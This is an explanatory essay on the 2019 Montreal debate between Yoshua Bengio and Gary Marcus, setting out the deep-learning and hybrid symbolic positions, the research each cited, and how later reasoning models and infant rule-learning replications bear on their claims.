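# The 2019 Montreal AI Debate between Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus

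## How the debate came about and what happened that evening

On 23 December 2019 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus met in Montreal to debate "the best way forward for AI". Deep learning, the technique behind most of the decade's progress, was by then very good at recognizing images and speech. Both men thought it reasoned poorly and failed too often on unfamiliar cases. Bengio wanted to extend deep learning until it could reason step by step, while Marcus wanted to combine it with an older method that uses explicit symbols, and to build more structure into machines before they start to learn.

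A year later, Marcus said the debate had been about whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability (Synced, *The Debate of the Next Decade*, 2020). His wording makes the two sound further apart than they were, since Bengio did not think the deep learning of 2019 was enough either.

### The two debaters

Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Pressenza's announcement of the debate, *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI*, described Mila as the world's largest university-based research group in deep learning. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton had joined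 Google and LeCun had joined Facebook, while Bengio remained a full-time professor, though he also cofounded the company Element AI in 2016, as Knight (2018) noted in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*.

Marcus came to AI from psychology. He did his graduate work at MIT with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, studied how children learn language, and by 2019 was a professor emeritus at New York University. He had also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning startup that Uber bought in 2016, and Robust.AI, which he was running at the time of the debate. In 2019 he and Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, a book for general readers about what the field was missing.

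### The terms they argued in

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. Marcus (2018) explains the idea in *Deep Learning* with a network that reads handwritten digits. The input units take in the pixels of an image, the output units stand for the ten digits, and "hidden" layers lie in between. During training, the program compares the network's answer with the correct label. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training on enough labeled images, the network correctly identifies most new ones. Deep learning is this kind of training applied to networks with many layers. Bengio and Marcus disagreed about how much more the term covers.

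Symbol manipulation instead applies operations to variables, such as x and y in the equation y = x + 2. Binding links a variable to a particular value. If x is bound to 3, addition gives 5. Nobody has to train a computer on x = 3 or x = 7,914, because addition applies to every number. Ordinary software works this way, and so did classical AI (nicknamed GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI"), the older approach in which people wrote the symbols and rules by hand and the machine searched through the consequences. Bengio set out his objections to classical AI three months before the debate in a lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2019). He argued that humans have to supply the knowledge but cannot put much of their common sense into words, and that the machine draws inferences but barely learns. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation.

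Bengio and Marcus agreed that the neural networks of the day were weak at out-of-distribution generalization, which means handling new inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Marcus has illustrated the problem since 1998 with an example he repeats in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Someone trains a simple network to copy binary numbers, so that 0010 goes in and 0010 comes out, but uses only even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. The network correctly copies even numbers it has not seen, such as 1110, but for 1111 it typically gives 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. A person who had seen the same few examples would answer 1111. Marcus acknowledges that a network's success in a given case depends a good deal on how the experimenter encodes the problem, so the example does not prove that every network must fail.

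One way to help a learner with unfamiliar cases is to give it a prior, or inductive bias, which is an assumption or structure that its designer builds in before it learns from any data. Most image-recognition networks of the time had one called convolution. It constrains the connections so that the network treats a circle in the top left of a picture the same way as one in the bottom right, and does not have to learn about circles separately at each position. Nobody in the debate objected to convolution. The harder question was how much more built-in structure a machine needs, and what kind.

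Bengio described his research program using two terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognizing a friend's face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 23 by 47 in one's head. Deep learning in 2019 was mostly good at System 1 tasks, and Bengio wanted to extend it to System 2.

### Two years of quarreling

The debate grew out of a public argument that began when Marcus posted his paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* on 2 January 2018. The paper lists ten concerns about deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its poor performance on anything far from the training examples. Marcus drew his evidence largely from other people's experiments. Researchers at the company Vicarious had found that a system that played the video game Breakout well failed when they changed the game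 slightly, for instance by moving the paddle to a different height. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen models that answer questions about a passage of text. When they inserted one irrelevant sentence into the passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. These results concerned particular systems from 2016 and 2017. Marcus recommended keeping deep learning as "one tool among many" rather than abandoning it, combining it with symbolic methods and borrowing ideas from developmental psychology.

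The reaction came about a day later. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) records ten tweets from Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, who called Marcus's article disappointing. Dietterich wrote that deep learning learns internal representations as well as mappings from input to output, and that deep-learning translation worked better than anything classical AI had produced. He preferred to think of deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out. LeCun agreed with him and said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. He also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, or training on labeled examples.

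Dietterich had a point. Marcus had defined deep learning, in its main use, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, and had left most of its other uses to a footnote. LeCun's complaint is harder to sustain, since the paper has a section on unsupervised learning that discusses LeCun's own work. In any case the dispute over what the words "deep learning" cover was already under way, almost two years before Bengio and Marcus shared a stage. (Marcus and LeCun had debated each other at New York University in October 2017, so this was not a first encounter.)

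Bengio became involved in November 2018, through an interview with Will Knight of MIT Technology Review. In part of the interview, he said that he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning, learning about causes, and exploring the world. Marcus tweeted the passage and added that it was "not unlike what I have been saying since 2012".

Marcus wrote in the New Yorker of 25 November 2012 that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines", and that it had no good way to represent causal relationships or perform logical inferences. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, his 2018 Nautilus essay about the quarrel, he described this as the first statement he knew of that deep learning would not be a panacea, though he allowed that he could be wrong.

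Several researchers took the tweet as a claim to priority, including Zachary Lipton, whom Marcus had thanked for comments on the January paper. They objected that the field already knew the difference between recognizing patterns and reasoning, so nobody could claim credit for pointing it out. Marcus asked in the same thread whether he hadn't said it first, which supported their reading of the tweet.

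The record supports Marcus on the narrow question, because the 2012 article names two of the things that Bengio named in 2018. That overlap does not show that Bengio had come round to Marcus's view. Bengio had already named reasoning as a goal three years before the interview. In a 2015 review of deep learning in Nature, he, LeCun and Hinton predicted that major progress would come from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning. The same passage calls for operations on large vectors, which are lists of numbers, to replace the rule-based handling of symbols, and Marcus quoted this part against them. He had better grounds for saying that the review contained almost nothing about deep learning's limits. Bengio was franker about those limits in the 2018 interview. Marcus described the shift as "an important change in view, or at least framing", and a change in framing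 seems the safer description.

The exchange with LeCun was rougher. By Marcus's account in Nautilus, LeCun claimed that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticize it because he did not develop algorithms himself. Marcus called the first claim false, since his own company had used deep learning, and the second absurd. LeCun's written position was more defensible than the one Marcus attributed to him. He did tell Marcus to stop making a career of criticism without offering practical alternatives, but he also wrote that anyone may criticize, and that people need to propose a solution only if they want credit for one.

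The argument went on through 2019. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a review of the year in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, traces it from Marcus's first challenges until the debate in December. An episode in October shows why it was so hard to settle. OpenAI presented a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. A network trained by trial and error controlled the fingers, but Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional symbolic procedure, worked out which moves to make. Marcus pointed out that deep learning had therefore not found the solution. Others replied that with more training the system could have learned that part too. Both could be right, because the replies were about a system OpenAI might have built rather than the one it had.

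### The evening at Mila

Vincent Boucher, president of Montreal.AI, organized and moderated the debate. It took place on a Monday from 6:30 to 8:30 p.m. at Mila, Bengio's own institute, although the advance notice in Pressenza had listed a 7:00 start. Admission was free, and Montreal.AI streamed the event live. Each man gave a short presentation with slides, and the two then talked with each other before taking questions from the audience.

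Both had set readings, which Montreal.AI posted on its event page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*. Bengio, who was presenting a research program in progress, chose a talk and five papers, all from 2017 or later. He had given the talk, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", twelve days earlier at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. The papers included "The Consciousness Prior", two on learning causal structure, and one on teaching language to a simulated agent with a human's help. Marcus, who was presenting a position he had held for twenty years and thought events had borne out, chose seven items, four of them from between 1998 and 2004. They included an experiment on rule learning in seven-month-old infants and chapters from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, which MIT Press made free to read in honor of the debate. He also assigned the 2018 appraisal and a chapter of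 *Rebooting AI*.

The source for two of Bengio's remarks that evening is Marcus, who is not a neutral witness. Marcus wrote in 2020 that Bengio had talked about techniques for passing variables by name, a standard device of symbol manipulation. In a conversation that MIT Technology Review published in March 2020, he recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. If he reported both correctly, Bengio was willing to accept much of what Marcus wanted, under a definition of deep learning broad enough to include it.

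In *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, Smith (2020) found that the two men agreed on building hybrid systems but differed on terminology and the history of the various methods. The review in The Batch called the conversation "remarkably civil" and noted that both saw a need for the two camps to collaborate. Tiernan Ray covered the debate for ZDNet the next day, with a headline about the devil being in the details, and four days later wrote a second piece on the dispute over the name "deep learning".

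### The written sequels

The two men started writing to each other within three days, in public. The event page has links to six pieces, four by Marcus and two by Bengio:

- 26 December 2019: Marcus, "Bengio-Marcus AI Debate Post Mortem, Part I: The Deep Learning Pivot"
- 26 December 2019: Bengio, "Response to Gary Marcus"
- 27 December 2019: Marcus, "A research program is not a set of techniques", his answer to that response
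- 27 December 2019: Bengio, "Yoshua's definition of Deep Learning"
- 1 January 2020: Marcus, "Deep learning, science, engineering, research, and terminology"
- 14 February 2020: Marcus, "The Next Decade in AI", a long paper proposing hybrid systems (the paper itself bears the date 17 February)

Boucher and Marcus later held two larger online debates, and Marcus moderated both. The first, on 23 December 2020, had 16 panelists by Synced's count. The second, on 23 December 2022, was about artificial general intelligence and had five panels. New Savanna's *AI DEBATE 3* (2023) reproduces the program of the second debate.

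## Bengio's case: reasoning within deep learning

Bengio argued in the debate that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework" (quoted in Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022, *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*). In his NeurIPS keynote, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), he said that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would not be enough, because networks still learned inefficiently from examples, depended on human labels and made stupid errors.

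Bengio mainly wanted System 2 to improve out-of-distribution generalization. In a later interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (March 2022), he gave the example of a North American who rents a car in London. Driving by habit alone would cause an accident, so the driver keeps the one changed rule in mind while still using everything else they know about roads and other drivers. Bengio said that machine learning had nothing like this at the time.

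A learner cannot generalize to new cases without priors, because many rules fit any finite set of training examples. Machine learning usually assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption fails in the London example. Bengio proposed replacing it with a few general priors about how the world is organized and how it changes.

Bengio shared several of classical AI's aims. His slides list manipulating variables, dividing knowledge into small exchangeable pieces, and generalizing systematically, which means recombining familiar concepts in ways that never occurred in training, such as breaking a car window with a headrest to escape. But he wanted to achieve these aims without hand-written rules. He thought that concepts need grounding in perception, that a system has to handle uncertainty, and that searching through possible conclusions is efficient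 only when trained intuition guides it. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), Bengio declined the label when an audience member described his plan as a hybrid.

Bengio had also told the writer Martin Ford in 2018 that "your brain is all neural networks", as TechTalks recalled. This is a good reason to expect that some neural network can reason, but a weaker reason to expect that adjusting an artificial network's weights will produce reasoning. Much of his reading list is meant to fill this gap.

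### A few concepts at a time

In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio uses "conscious" to describe whatever a person can report in words, not subjective experience. He borrows from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's many unconscious processes communicate through a channel that carries only a few items at once and makes them available to all the processes.

In Bengio's version for machines, a network first turns its input into many numbers that together represent the whole situation. Attention, a mechanism Bengio's group introduced in 2014 and 2015, then selects a few elements. It weights each element by relevance and passes on mainly those with the highest weights. The selected elements form a small "conscious state", which can go into memory and influences the next selection, so a chain of these states can serve as a line of reasoning. Each element has a value and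 a key, which works like a name and identifies what the value refers to in later steps.

The prior itself is an assumption about the world, namely that people can make reliable predictions about abstract things from very few other things. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves only a hand, a ball and the ground, and it is almost always true. To put this mathematically, take abstract variables V₁ to Vₙ. Their joint distribution gives a probability for every combination of values, and Bengio assumes that it breaks up into a product:

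P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … × fₘ(Sₘ) / Z

Each S is a subset of the variables. Each factor f is a number, high when the values in its subset fit together and low when they do not, and Z scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a factor graph, and it is sparse when every subset is small. The first version of Bengio's paper, from September 2017, had no factor graph. He added it in a revision, and the last revision before the debate came out three weeks ahead of it.

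This assumption fits raw images poorly. Predicting every pixel in a video of a pile of blocks toppling is extremely difficult, but predicting whether the blocks will fall off the table may be easy. Bengio hoped that a network trained to find small groups of variables that predict one another would learn something like the concepts people have words for. However, the paper reports no experiments, and he left open how to train the attention mechanism. Rewarding accurate predictions is not enough, because the network could always attend to something trivially easy to predict.

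In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), including Bengio, built a network on a related idea. They assumed that the world consists of processes that run mostly on their own, like two balls that strongly affect each other only when they collide. A recurrent network handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward. Theirs has several modules, each with its own state and weights. At every step, the network scores how relevant the new input is to each module. Only the modules with the highest scores update, while the others keep their states. The active modules can then draw information from the rest through attention.

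In one test, each network received a short sequence of characters, then a long run of blank inputs, and then had to reproduce the characters. The researchers trained the networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. With 50 blanks, every network had an error of 0.00. With 200, the modular network still had an error of 0.00 in all four configurations. The error of an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, rose to 3.56 or 4.32 depending on its size. The error rose to 0.54 for a transformer (a network built around attention) and to 0.13 for a relational memory core, which also uses attention.

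This task suits the design unusually well because a longer run of blanks does not affect a module that is not updating. Results on a harder test were less consistent. The researchers trained networks to recognize handwritten digits one pixel at a time at a resolution of 14 by 14, then tested them at 19 by 19. With four of its six modules active at each step, the modular network got 73.4% right, compared with 54.2% for the best rival. With five active, it got 43.1%, worse than most of the rivals. The benefit therefore depended on the number of active modules, which the researchers had to choose. A later version added a shared workspace, which brought the design closer to the theory of consciousness that had inspired it. In *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (2021), Bengio reported that this version found its goal in 96% of unfamiliar four-room mazes, compared with 72% for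 the original modules.

### Telling cause from effect

Data from a single distribution generally cannot show which of two correlated variables causes the other. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed using changes in the distribution to find out.

Let A be whether it is raining and B whether people have their umbrellas open. A model can describe the two together as P(A)P(B|A), by learning how often it rains and how rain affects umbrella use. It can also use P(B)P(A|B), by learning how often umbrellas are open and how likely rain is when they are. Both versions can fit the same data perfectly.

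Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and umbrellas are open on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A wet season then raises the share of rainy days to 60%. People's habits stay the same, so P(B|A) is still 90% and 10%, and only the figure for rain has to change in the first model. Every figure in the second model has to change, because umbrellas are now open on 58% of days instead of 26%, and the probability of rain given an open umbrella has risen from 69% to 93%.

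The difference grows with the number of possible values. If A and B can each take 10 values, P(A) consists of ten probabilities that add up to 1, so 9 of them are free. P(B|A) needs such a list for each of the ten values of A, which makes 90 free parameters. The model P(A)P(B|A) therefore has 99 free parameters, as does P(B)P(A|B). When only P(A) changes, the first model must relearn 9 parameters, because its other 90 are still correct. The second must relearn all 99, because P(B) changes and so does P(A|B), which by Bayes' rule equals P(B|A)P(A)/P(B).

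The number of examples a model needs grows roughly in line with the number of parameters it has to learn, so the model with the right causal direction should recover faster. The test gives both models the same few examples from the new distribution, adds up each model's prediction errors as it adapts, and favors the one with the smaller total. It works without telling the learner what changed. Bengio and colleagues ran this test 10,000 times with 10-valued variables and found that the correct model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and disappeared after enough data, because by then the wrong model had also relearned everything.

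The method also fits into ordinary deep learning, because it learns causal structure through the same kind of gradual adjustment that sets a network's weights. A single adjustable number represents the learner's confidence that A causes B, and after each change of distribution the training algorithm moves it toward the model that adapted better. Another paper on Bengio's reading list extended the approach to small graphs with more than two variables.

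The method depends on the change affecting the cause. If P(B|A) changes instead, the correct model has to relearn 90 parameters and the wrong one 99, so the two are much harder to tell apart. The experiments also used artificial data. When the learner had to work out the two variables from raw observations, those observations were just a rotated version of the variables, which Bengio called the "simplest possible scenario". *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) objected that waiting for two models to adapt takes a long time, and proposed measuring how well each model generalizes to the new data instead.

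### The case restated

Goyal and Bengio (2020) combined these ideas into a general program in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. Their starting hypothesis was that a few principles, "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics", might explain human and animal intelligence. Deep learning already used some, including convolution and attention. They proposed several more:

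- Abstract variables act as causes and effects.
- A change in distribution comes from an intervention on a few of them.
- The same piece of knowledge applies to many different objects.
- Each dependency involves only a few variables.
- People explain events through short causal chains, even when the events are far apart in time.
- Goals and context influence how a system processes its input.

They hoped that, this way, a machine would learn relationships that still hold when circumstances change. They contrasted Einstein's equation relating mass and energy, which holds whatever else happens, with a formula in which a country's GDP grows 5% a year. The GDP formula may fit the past well and then fail.

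In the paper's revised text, which covers work up to 2022, they call larger datasets and more computing "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". They cite the paper on OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 here, so they were considering the most ambitious scaling of the time. But they also accept Max Welling's description of priors as "training data in disguise". More data can make up for a weak prior, and even a good prior may help less when the dataset is very large. This makes "insufficient" harder to defend for systems that train on a large part of the internet. Their case is stronger for new tasks with few examples, though they acknowledged that combining their priors in one system was still mostly an open question.

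### Kahneman on the two systems

Kahneman did not entirely endorse how AI researchers were using his terms. In early 2020 he appeared with Bengio, Hinton and LeCun at AAAI, a major AI conference, and said that "System 2 does involve certain manipulation of symbols". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) quote this as support for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which they had worked on for two decades. Kahneman also said that System 1 "certainly knows language", whereas Bengio had labeled it "non-linguistic" in his keynote slides.

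The remark about symbols is a weaker objection to Bengio's position than it may seem, because he also wanted machines to manipulate variables, and Kahneman was describing what people do without specifying what kind of machinery does it. Bengio thought the brain has no separate part for System 2. He said in 2022 that "It's all a neural net and it's all system one", and that System 2 is the name for whatever passes through the bottleneck.

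Kahneman went further at the second Montreal debate in December 2020. Hamilton and colleagues report him saying that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been". The event's page, *AI DEBATE 2* (2020), lists his talk as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". These points count as much against researchers who equated System 1 with neural networks and System 2 with logic as they do against Bengio. For Bengio, they mean that only results from machines, not the psychology, could establish that he had picked the right priors.

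### What came of the program

Neural networks did develop slow, step-by-step reasoning, mostly through a different method. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training algorithm increases the likelihood of the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model to become widely known.

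Bengio recognized this as System 2. In a Financial Times article of 19 November 2024, *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, he wrote that a lack of internal deliberation had long been one of AI's main weaknesses, and that there was now a chance of closing the gap to human-level reasoning. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o had scored about 13% and o1 scored 83%. He thought o1 still could not plan over long periods. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that reasoning models had made advances in reasoning, programming and abstraction that he and others had thought were "still many years into the future". Planning was still the biggest gap, but he cited measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months.

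The evidence favors the thesis Bengio defended in Montreal, that neural networks can reason in sequence. The evidence for his particular priors is much weaker. The reasoning models whose designs are public are mostly transformers, without competing recurrent modules or an explicit causal graph, though they do rely heavily on attention. A chain of thought also looks something like Bengio's series of conscious states, since it deals with a few concepts at a time, in words, and each step affects the next. But the models learned this from human writing and from practice on problems, without a built-in sparse factor graph. One could argue that reinforcement learning was the missing prior, because Goyal and Bengio allow that a prior can lie in the training method as well as in the architecture. That would preserve their claim that scale alone was insufficient, but it would also make the claim far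 less specific.

It is harder to say how well this reasoning carries over to unfamiliar cases, which Bengio wanted System 2 to handle. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly the evidence shifted back and forth. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles became complex enough. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that the experiment's design had confounded this conclusion. Reasoning models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a feat that Marcus and Davis agreed was very hard even for people who go on to be successful mathematicians. Research from the Santa Fe Institute then showed that models could do well on a set of visual analogy puzzles through superficial shortcuts.

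The shortcuts are a real concern because a method that works for the wrong reason may fail when the puzzles change. But they do not account for the olympiad results, since the olympiad sets new problems each year and solving them takes long chains of argument. The Apple findings concern particular models from 2025 and are a poor guide to what later models can do.

Bengio has returned to the idea of a network that looks for causal explanations, now mainly to make AI honest and safe. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described "a neural net with some extra apparatus around it, like chain-of-thought style". It would propose explanations for its data, including causal ones, in ordinary language and estimate how likely each is to be true. He expects to build it with the tools behind today's most advanced models, but to change the training objective and how the data is presented.

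## Marcus's case: symbols and innate structure added to learning

Marcus also wanted machines that reason about causes and cope with unfamiliar situations. He liked Bengio's work on modules and causal learning but did not expect it to be enough. In *The Next Decade in AI*, which he called in part a reflection on the debate, he set out what he thought was missing. His goal was "robust" AI, which did not have to be superhuman but had to apply what it knows reliably to a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult does.

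One of his examples is a child left alone at noon with a closed jar that contains a cookie. Five minutes later the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. Anyone can work out that the child opened the jar, took the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. They can also tell that taking the cookie came before eating it, and that nobody knows whether the child ate it before or after closing the jar. Marcus thought a machine would need four things to do this dependably:

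- a hybrid architecture, which can both learn from data and manipulate symbols
- a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, such as what containers do
- a way to reason with that knowledge
- a "cognitive model" of the situation, which keeps track of this particular jar, cookie and child as things change

Marcus's central claim was that systems without structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", the language model OpenAI released in 2019. He argued that they would get some things right from statistics but would be unreliable.

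Marcus wanted to combine the strengths of classical AI and neural networks, not go back to classical AI alone. Classical AI's largest attempt at common sense was CYC, which Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write everyday knowledge in formal logic. CYC could draw subtle conclusions about who knew what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus conceded that the project had taken thousands of person-years and that most people who knew of it thought it a failure. GPT-2 absorbed huge amounts of text with no hand-coding, but it reasoned badly. Marcus pointed out that some successful systems already combined the two approaches. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to evaluate Go positions and a conventional tree search to look ahead, and it played worse without the search.

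Marcus was arguing against prominent opponents. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* describes a 2015 talk at Stanford, "Aetherial Symbols", in which Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the substance physicists once wrongly believed light needed to travel.

### Why the network gets 1111 wrong

Marcus's case for symbols starts from the network that learns to copy even binary numbers and then turns 1111 into 1110. The error follows from how back-propagation works. Suppose the network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a hidden layer in between. After each example, the training algorithm changes every weight by this amount:

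change in weight = −(step size) × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

The last digit of an even binary number is 0, so the last input unit has an activity of 0 in every training example. This makes the product 0, and the weights leading out of that unit keep their initial random values. The correct value for the last output unit is also always 0, so training pushes that unit toward 0 whatever the other digits are. The network learns to copy 1s in the first three places, but this doesn't teach the last output unit to copy a 1. Marcus found that adding hidden units or hidden layers did not help.

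A programmer would write something like "for every position i, set output i equal to input i", where i is a variable and the computer performs the same operation whichever position i is bound to. The program works on odd numbers whether or not anyone has tried it on one. Marcus also mentions a system that had learned to add 1s correctly up to 1+1+1+1+1+1 = 6 but failed from seven 1s onward, which would be unacceptable for a loop in ordinary software.

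One less drastic fix for the copying problem is to force the network to use the same weights at every position, so that whatever it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus accepts that people can engineer many fixes for this one task. But sharing weights works because the designer decided beforehand that all positions are alike, so the network did not learn this crucial part from the examples.

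The same is true of the program, which is why Marcus did not think symbols were sufficient. A programmer wrote the instruction about position i, and variables and operations do not explain how a person arrives at it after seeing four examples. In the early 1990s, he and Pinker had proposed that a rule adds *-ed* to any regular English verb, including one a child has never heard before, while a memory resembling a neural network stores exceptions such as *sang*.

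### What infants can and cannot do

Marcus counted an experiment that he and three colleagues published in Science in 1999 among the most compelling behavioral evidence that people manipulate variables. They played seven-month-old infants two minutes of artificial speech in which every three-syllable "sentence" followed one pattern. Some infants heard ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked toward a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the new sentence broke the pattern they had heard. The average was 9.0 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds when the sentence followed the pattern.

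A second experiment used syllables chosen to rule out a confound in the consonants, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The third compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing one, and all 16 looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

The infants could not have relied on statistics about which syllable follows which, because the test syllables were new. Marcus's team also trained a simple recurrent network on the sentences, and it failed on the new syllables for much the same reason as the copying network. They concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

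Neural network researchers disagreed. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) discusses ten networks that others proposed in reply. Michiro Negishi kept the recurrent design but used continuous numbers to represent each syllable's vowel height and place of articulation. His network made larger errors on sentences that broke the pattern, as expected if it had learned the pattern. Marcus answered that a unit that can take any value and pass it on unchanged already acts as a variable. Alhama and Zuidema were not convinced, because the network's hidden layer does not pass values on unchanged. They also thought that some of the other networks could count as hybrids, and that the modelers had used such different standards of success that their results were hard to compare. They noted that Marcus's own explanation describes the rule but not the process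 by which an infant finds it.

A more decisive reply came after the debate, in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers agreed that networks of the kind Marcus had tested cannot learn a general notion of sameness, and gave a mathematical argument for it. They traced the failure to how those networks represent inputs. If each object has its own input unit, a new object activates a unit whose weights were never adjusted in training. They instead represented each object by a list of numbers, either random or learned by a network on another task, so that a new object was a new combination of values on units already used in training. Networks trained with these representations could tell same from different, and produce ABA sequences, with objects that had never appeared in training.

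Marcus was therefore right about the networks he tested but wrong to conclude that a network needs built-in symbolic operations to solve such problems. He could still point to the infants' speed, since they seemed to have needed two minutes, whereas Geiger and colleagues likened their networks' learning to that of animals that need hundreds or even thousands of trials.

It is now doubtful that the infants learned the rule at all, though the first large check was encouraging. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018) combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25, measured as the difference in looking time divided by its standard deviation and adjusted for small samples. The effects in the 1999 experiments were 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19. Infants did better with meaningful material, such as speech or pictures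 of animals, than with tones or abstract shapes. The team checked whether selective publication had produced the whole effect and concluded that it had not.

Two later replications did not find the effect. In *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) played the original recordings to 96 infants at four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds when sentences broke the pattern and 6.52 seconds when they followed it. The synthetic English syllables may have been too unfamiliar for Dutch infants to detect the pattern. Some of the same researchers were already working on a much larger project, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), which made new recordings of sounds common to many languages. It analyzed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months at 30 laboratories. The data were about 30 times as likely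 if there was no effect as if there was one. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no significant effect, and neither did the 19 infants who most closely matched those in the 1999 study in age, language and method.

This null result should count for more than the meta-analysis, because the laboratories fixed their design and analysis in advance and reported every sample, while a meta-analysis depends heavily on what people chose to publish. Something about the new recordings may still have interfered with the result. Nor does the result show that people manage without variables, since any adult can apply the word *sister* to a family they have never met. But Marcus no longer has good evidence that the ability appears within months of birth, which had made it look innate.

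### How much to build in

His other argument for innate structure, which does not depend on infants, is that a learner that starts with some knowledge has fewer possibilities to search through. He thought convolution had already proved this.

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. Connecting every pixel to every unit in a second layer of the same size takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional layer can use just nine weights, arranged in a three-by-three grid. It slides the grid across the image, and at each position it multiplies each of the nine pixels underneath by the weight above it and adds up the results. Sharing the weights makes the network treat every position alike. In 1989 LeCun showed that building in this kind of structure made a network better at recognizing digits.

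By Marcus's account, Bengio said during the debate that it was acceptable to specify convolution in advance because it would take only "three lines of code", but he worried about going far beyond that, especially with priors that take more than a few bits to specify. Marcus told him not to worry about the bits. More than 90% of the human genome is expressed as the brain develops, he said, and many genes are active only in particular areas, which gives the brain a detailed structure from the start. A modest number of genes can do this because the genome works as a compressed set of building instructions. Marcus also quotes Kevin Mitchell, who wrote after the debate that the genome cannot specify every neuron and connection but has plenty of room for innate priors. Computers have room for even more priors.

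This is a good argument against the view that nature allows only tiny priors. But it is little evidence of what the priors are, since a gene that is active in the developing brain may help to build cells without encoding anything about objects or time. Biology aside, one reason to prefer short priors is that a designer who builds in a lot has more chances to be wrong, and the data may not be able to correct the mistakes. AI researchers also have to find their priors without the countless generations of selection that tested those of animals.

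Marcus suggested starting with space, time and causality, which philosophers and psychologists since Kant have long proposed as innate. With Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he had written out general axioms about containers, for example that two objects cannot overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. From enough such axioms, a machine might infer that the water in a lidded kettle can come out only through the spout, even if the kettle looks unlike any it has seen. Marcus knew of no system that could learn axioms like these, though he thought some could be innate and the rest learned. Bengio also wanted more priors than convolution, as his later list with Goyal shows, but he wanted to build in a few general principles and have the machine learn specific knowledge, such as how kettles work.

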